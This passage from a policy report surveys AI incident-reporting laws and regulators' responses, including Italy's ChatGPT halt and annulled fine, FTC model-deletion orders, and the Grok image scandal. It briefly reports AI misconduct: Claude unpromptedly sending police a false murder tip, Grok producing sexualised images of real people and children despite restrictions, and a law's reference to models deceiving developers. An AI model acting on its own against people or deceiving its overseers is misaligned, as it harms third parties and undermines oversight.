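All those accounts were voluntary. Newer rules require some developers to report incidents to the authorities, but they cover a much narrower class of events.

| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
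| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |

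California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Under the law, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as help with weapons of mass destruction, crime that the AI commits autonomously, and loss of control.

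Signing the EU code is optional, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

None of the seven incidents in the comparison would clearly have met California's definition, even if the law had existed and covered those models. Grok's praise of Hitler injured nobody directly. Lee Luda exposed intimate messages, but privacy violations aren't among the harms the definition lists. GPT-4o encouraged rash decisions, but the harm was a small amount to each of many people, and the definition covers single incidents. Claude sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police without any user requesting it, but the tip hurt no one.

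The American and European rules differ most clearly on suicide. If one person dies by suicide after a chatbot has encouraged them over several months, California's law would probably not require a report, because one death is far below the threshold of 50 and a chatbot that gives bad advice hasn't necessarily escaped anyone's control. The EU code would give the company ten days to report the death, provided that the model had contributed to it. That is hard to establish when the person was already ill, and the company holds most of the evidence.

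The argument for high reporting thresholds is that an operator with 1,000 harmful conversations a day can't usefully file 1,000 reports, and an office that receives too many reports of insults might overlook one about an attempt to make a pathogen. But with a threshold of 50 deaths, the state learns little from near misses. A company that already reviews its conversations could provide a monthly count of confirmed harmful replies, sorted by kind, with little extra work.

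The public will see even less, because California's incident reports are closed to public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Legislators and the governor may receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. Outsiders will continue to learn about smaller failures mostly from users' screenshots and from journalists. Volunteers collect the journalists' articles in the AI Incident Database, where Lee Luda is incident 106.

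## What regulators have done after harmful outputs

A company decides how to respond to most harmful outputs unless an authority steps in. Depending on the law, the authority can order the company to stop a service, pay a fine, delete data or a model, change the product, or hand over information. Orders to stop a service have usually taken effect within days. A court annulled the best-known fine, Italy's against OpenAI, after 15 months.

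### Stopping a service

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal ground for its training data and no way of keeping young children out. Because a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, OpenAI closed the service to Italian users.

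On 11 April, the Garante offered to suspend the halt if OpenAI made certain changes. One was a privacy policy explaining how the company used people's data (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI also had to let people object to the use of their data for training, check users' ages and run an information campaign in the Italian media. It published the policy, added an opt-out and an age check, and offered to delete false statements about people, though it said it could not yet correct them. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

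Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the halt with improving a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The timing supports this, since OpenAI had run ChatGPT for four months without these measures and added them within a month of losing one market.

The Garante had used the same power eight weeks earlier against Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. It was concerned about sexual replies to children and the app's effect on emotionally fragile people. That month, Luka disabled erotic role play for users everywhere, and some adults grieved as if they had lost a partner. Luka later restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The Garante conditionally suspended its order that June.

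Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and used for training. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

| Service | Who ordered the halt | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italy | 2 February 2023 | Suspended in June 2023, on conditions |
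| ChatGPT | Italy | 30 March 2023 | Back on 28 April 2023, after changes |
| DeepSeek | Italy | 30 January 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 |
| Clothoff | Italy | October 2025 | Aimed at a company in the British Virgin Islands |
| Grok | Indonesia and Malaysia | 10–11 January 2026 | Lifted within about three weeks, after promises from X |

Clothoff is an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Garante Privacy (2026) describes its halt as provisional.

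Halting a service gives an authority the most influence over a company that wants its customers back and can fix the problem, and less over one that won't cooperate. DeepSeek also publishes open weights, so people in Italy can run its models on their own computers without using the service that the Garante halted.

### Fines

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. On 26 January 2024 it brought formal charges, and on 20 December it announced a fine of €15 million, which SecurityWeek's *Italy’s Privacy Watchdog Fines OpenAI for ChatGPT’s Violations* put at $15.6 million. The decision itself, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), traces the case to press reports about the bug. It accused OpenAI of five things:

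- failing to report the data breach to the Garante
- training its models without first identifying a legal ground for using personal data
- giving people inadequate information about that use
- having no system to check users' ages
- not running the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023

OpenAI also had to pay for a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The company called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned.

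On 18 March 2026, Rome's civil court annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to the training data. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, when a company handles data across several EU countries, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment, 20 days after the Garante had brought its charges and more than eight months before the Garante decided on the fine.

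The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing breaches. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected that distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has been made. The opinion "mainly" concerns continuing breaches, and the judge read that word as leaving room for finished ones. If jurisdiction depended on the kind of breach, a court would also have to examine the merits of a case to determine who could decide it.

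The court ruled on only this one of OpenAI's ten objections, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the charges.

In *Establish, Then Escape*, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga doubt that Ireland can punish violations that ended before OpenAI was established there. Ireland's authority depends on that establishment, which did not exist in 2023. The clearest example is OpenAI's failure to report a data breach. The 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed on 23 March 2023, a day before the company even registered its Irish subsidiary. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority in Europe can now punish that failure.

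Under the 2019 opinion, the case continues before the new lead authority, which partly answers the objection. But the opinion is non-binding guidance, and it doesn't settle whether the new authority may fine a company for conduct that ended before that authority had any connection to the case. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to decide. The objection is weaker for the training data, since OpenAI has continued to train models on personal data and Ireland can examine what the company does now.

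In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). No appeal seems to have been reported since. Outside Europe, a Canadian investigation did reach the merits, and regulators found in May that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start (PPC Land, 2026).

The ruling gives other companies a way out of pending cases. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no establishment in the EU. If it opened one and got it recognised a month before the first fine, all those cases would have to move. The GDPR would still let national authorities take urgent measures for up to three months when people's rights are at risk. They might therefore still be able to order a halt like the one in March 2023, even if they could not issue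 a fine.

The count in the subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum article, "One Fine, Zero Survivors", covers only the period when ChatGPT was launched. Italy fined Luka €5 million over Replika in April 2025 and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the role-play chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists shortcomings in the company's privacy notice, safeguards for minors and age checks. The company was also late in assessing the risks to people's data and in naming a representative in the EU. The law requires such a representative only from companies without an EU establishment, so the argument that defeated the OpenAI fine would probably not help Character Technologies.

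Data protection fines are rare and often contested. PPC Land reports that 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023, and that courts have annulled or are still considering nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since 2018. The campaign group noyb says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against big companies. That share may rise, because billions are still under appeal. But a fine that arrives seven years later will have little influence on how a company launches its next chatbot.

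### Deleting data and models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of that ban, so it needs other ways to take away what the company gained.

The clearest case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition software, which it offered to business customers. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and every model it had developed from users' photos.

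The FTC has used the remedy in other cases:

- In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company was already bankrupt.
- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid $1.5 million, because children's privacy law does allow fines.
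- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images of shoppers and the face recognition models made from them, after its system had wrongly flagged people as shoplifters.

These orders have held mainly because no one contested them. Most were settlements, so no court had to decide whether destroying a model was proportionate. The companies also lost little by deleting the models. By the time it settled, for example, Everalbum had closed the Ever app, and it said its newest face recognition model did not use data from Ever's users.

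None of these orders concerned a large chatbot. The European Data Protection Board accepts that an authority may order the deletion of a whole model if no milder measure would work, but a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would argue that a milder measure was enough. The nearest chatbot example is Lee Luda's model, which Scatter Lab itself decided to discard.

Regulators can stop a company from using data more easily before a model has been trained on it. In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. Meta resumed in May 2025, after improving its notices, making it easier to object and adding steps to remove identifying details.

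In August 2024, the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order against X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to permanently stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August for this purpose, and the authority ended the case in September. The agreement did not settle the wider question of X's use of public posts to train Grok, and the authority opened a new inquiry into it in April 2025.

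Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls much of this work supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) sets out what the regulator learned from 2021 to 2025 about the legal basis for training, people's right to object and the use of children's data. On 4 December 2026, it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks in talks with several global technology companies about AI agents and model training. Talks can change a company's plans before any harm occurs, as they did with Meta. However, other companies learn less from talks than from a published decision, because talks produce no ruling on what the law requires.

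### Changing the product

In late December 2025, people on X began tagging Grok under photographs and asking it to undress the people in them. Grok posted the edited pictures as public replies. Many of the pictures showed real women in transparent bikinis or sexual poses, and some showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in those 11 days. An AI model sorted the sample, and people checked the images that seemed to show children. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. Multiplying these counts by about 231, the number of posted images for each one sampled, gives the estimated totals.

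With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The group counted any realistic picture of a person in a sexual pose or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It had not seen the users' requests, so it could not tell how many people had agreed to the edit or how revealing the original photo had been. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Even a tenth of that number would be an enormous failure, but the estimate doesn't support "at least", because 23,000 is the middle of the range and some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition.

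On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to use the image tools in Grok's replies. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal. Reuters reporters then gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later that month. The restrictions had reduced the sexualised images appearing publicly on X, but people could still make them in private.

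#### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful content online. Each year, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create and reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, order temporary measures while it investigates, or make the company's own promises binding.

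X had already filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk that it had under control. Across the reports, X treated protecting minors mostly as keeping children off the platform, which does not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

Whether X broke the law by not assessing Grok depends partly on whether Grok belongs to X. Vergnolle examined how the companies and their software are connected and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X had to assess it either way. Her argument is strongest for the version that replies to posts, because its pictures were published on X. It is harder to apply to a separate Grok app whose pictures never reach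 the platform.

On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, Vergnolle said its outcome was still undecided. She considers the case a test of the whole law because child abuse images are the most clearly illegal kind of content.

Vergnolle also points to weaknesses inside xAI. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. She cites a lawsuit that accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. The images Grok produced don't prove this, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and pornography of adults may be able to combine the two. If the accusation is true, xAI has a serious problem with its training data as well as its product, and limiting what users may ask for would not fix the data.

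#### New rules for particular products

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice; the other eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025. A company that violates a prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

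An app such as Clothoff is an easy case because its purpose is to undress people. General chatbots that can edit photographs will be harder, because a tool that can remove a coat can also produce a nude image. An authority will have to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. The Reuters tests suggest a practical way to do this, which is to repeat the forbidden request many times in varied wording and publish how often the system complies.

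California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot has to remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit pictures and suggestions.

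People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. An operator that left out the reminders for 10,000 minors would owe at least $10 million if each minor could show an injury. Showing the injury is the difficult part. A court can also order an operator to comply.

A regulator can later withdraw an order to change a product. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

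### Handing over information

Regulators often begin by questioning the company, because it holds most of the evidence. The EU's AI Office has the newest powers of this kind, and began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers.

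The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents companies that received them, says they were less simple than the title suggested. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler infers that the Office expects companies to have finished their preparations, including completing their documentation and appointing an EU representative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could matter more than the questionnaires, because an employee or a business customer may know about a fault that the developer left out of its answers.

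#### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's rules for very large services, making it the first AI chatbot subject to them. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission classed it as a search engine. The Commission needed a category of this kind because the DSA deals with services that carry or find other people's content, while a chatbot writes its own. The label fits well when ChatGPT searches the web and summarises what it finds, but it fits awkwardly when a user has a long private conversation about suicide that involves no search.

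OpenAI had four months from the designation, until about the end of December, to meet the additional duties. The main one is to assess and reduce the risks that the service creates in several areas:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being
- fundamental rights
- elections and public security

The DSA also requires a yearly independent audit and data access for approved researchers. Before the announcement, Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface said that OpenAI already had to manage risks under the AI Act, but that the DSA could widen the scope of that duty. The AI Act's most demanding duties concern large-scale dangers from the model, while a DSA assessment should also cover how the finished service responds to a distressed teenager.

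If OpenAI follows the same timeline as the first very large platforms, the public won't see its risk report until spring 2028. The Commission designated those platforms in April 2023, and they published their reports in November 2024. X's reports show that an assessment is of little use if the company leaves out the part of its service that does the harm. The Commission could prevent the same omission by telling OpenAI at the start which features its report has to cover, such as memory, image tools and conversations that don't use search.

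#### Subpoenas and lawsuits in the United States

American authorities have mostly used subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. In June 2026 several states sent one to OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that critics said the chatbot had encouraged people who were thinking about suicide or crime, and questioned its use of health data. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and pointed to its parental controls and age-prediction system.

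Earlier that month, Florida's attorney general had gone further and sued OpenAI after two shootings. The alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attacks. OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly urged both individuals to seek real-world help and that it had cooperated with the police in both cases. The stored conversations should show what ChatGPT said. It is much harder to determine whether its answers made a difference, especially if the same information was easy to find elsewhere.

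The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. In September 2025, the agency had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots, but this was for a study, not an investigation of any one company.

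None of these American demands is a finding that a company broke the law, but they can affect a company before any such finding is made. Both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires them to warn investors about serious legal risks. Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The other disclosure duties in this field apply without an investigation. These are the training-data summaries that xAI is fighting in California and the rules on reporting serious incidents. Regulators can learn more with a subpoena, which can cover internal messages and test results, but the public may never see what the company hands over.

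### Enforcing old laws or writing new ones

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition. The DSA already required X to deal with the risks of Grok, and child abuse images were already illegal, yet the Commission had issued no decision by the time the new ban took effect. The Commission takes the opposite view on its AI Act page, where it calls existing legislation insufficient for the specific challenges of AI. Judging between these views requires checking, case by case, whether an authority lacked a rule or lacked the speed and staff to use one.

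The Commission had a rule that covered Grok's pictures on X, and it had the power to impose temporary measures. But X announced its restrictions in January after a public outcry, before the Commission had opened its formal investigation. The new ban covers cases that the DSA doesn't, because it applies to the tool itself. It covers an undressing app with 100,000 users, far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million, and it still applies when someone makes a picture at home and never posts it on a platform.

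The new ban fills a smaller legal gap than it seems to. Italy had already ordered Clothoff to stop under the GDPR, since editing a photograph of a real person means processing personal data. That order was hard to enforce because the company is in the British Virgin Islands, and the new ban will be hard to enforce for the same reason.

The OpenAI fine is a better argument for changing the law than for enforcing it more vigorously. The Garante investigated for well over a year and reached a decision, but it lost in court because the GDPR has no clear rule for a company that opens an EU office in the middle of a case. Under the same rules, more enforcement would only lead to more annulled fines. Legislators could add a sentence to the GDPR to settle which authority may punish earlier breaches, or the Court of Justice could settle the question.

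A specific law also helps with suicide and companion chatbots. Florida's lawsuit and the FTC's investigation rely on general rules, under which the authorities may have to show that a company misled its customers or that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. Under SB 243, a regulator or a parent can check in an afternoon whether an operator has published its suicide procedure. This requirement is also much easier for the company to meet, because a procedure published on a website may not work in a conversation.

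New duties also need people to enforce them. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 in total, according to PPC Land. The authority blamed its procedures, which require paper originals and duplicates, and asked parliament to reform them. Simpler procedures and extra investigators would help such an office more than another prohibited practice would. For the large platforms, a deadline for the Commission might help most. If it had to decide within, say, 90 days whether to impose temporary measures, X would have known by the end of April 2026 what it had to change in Grok.
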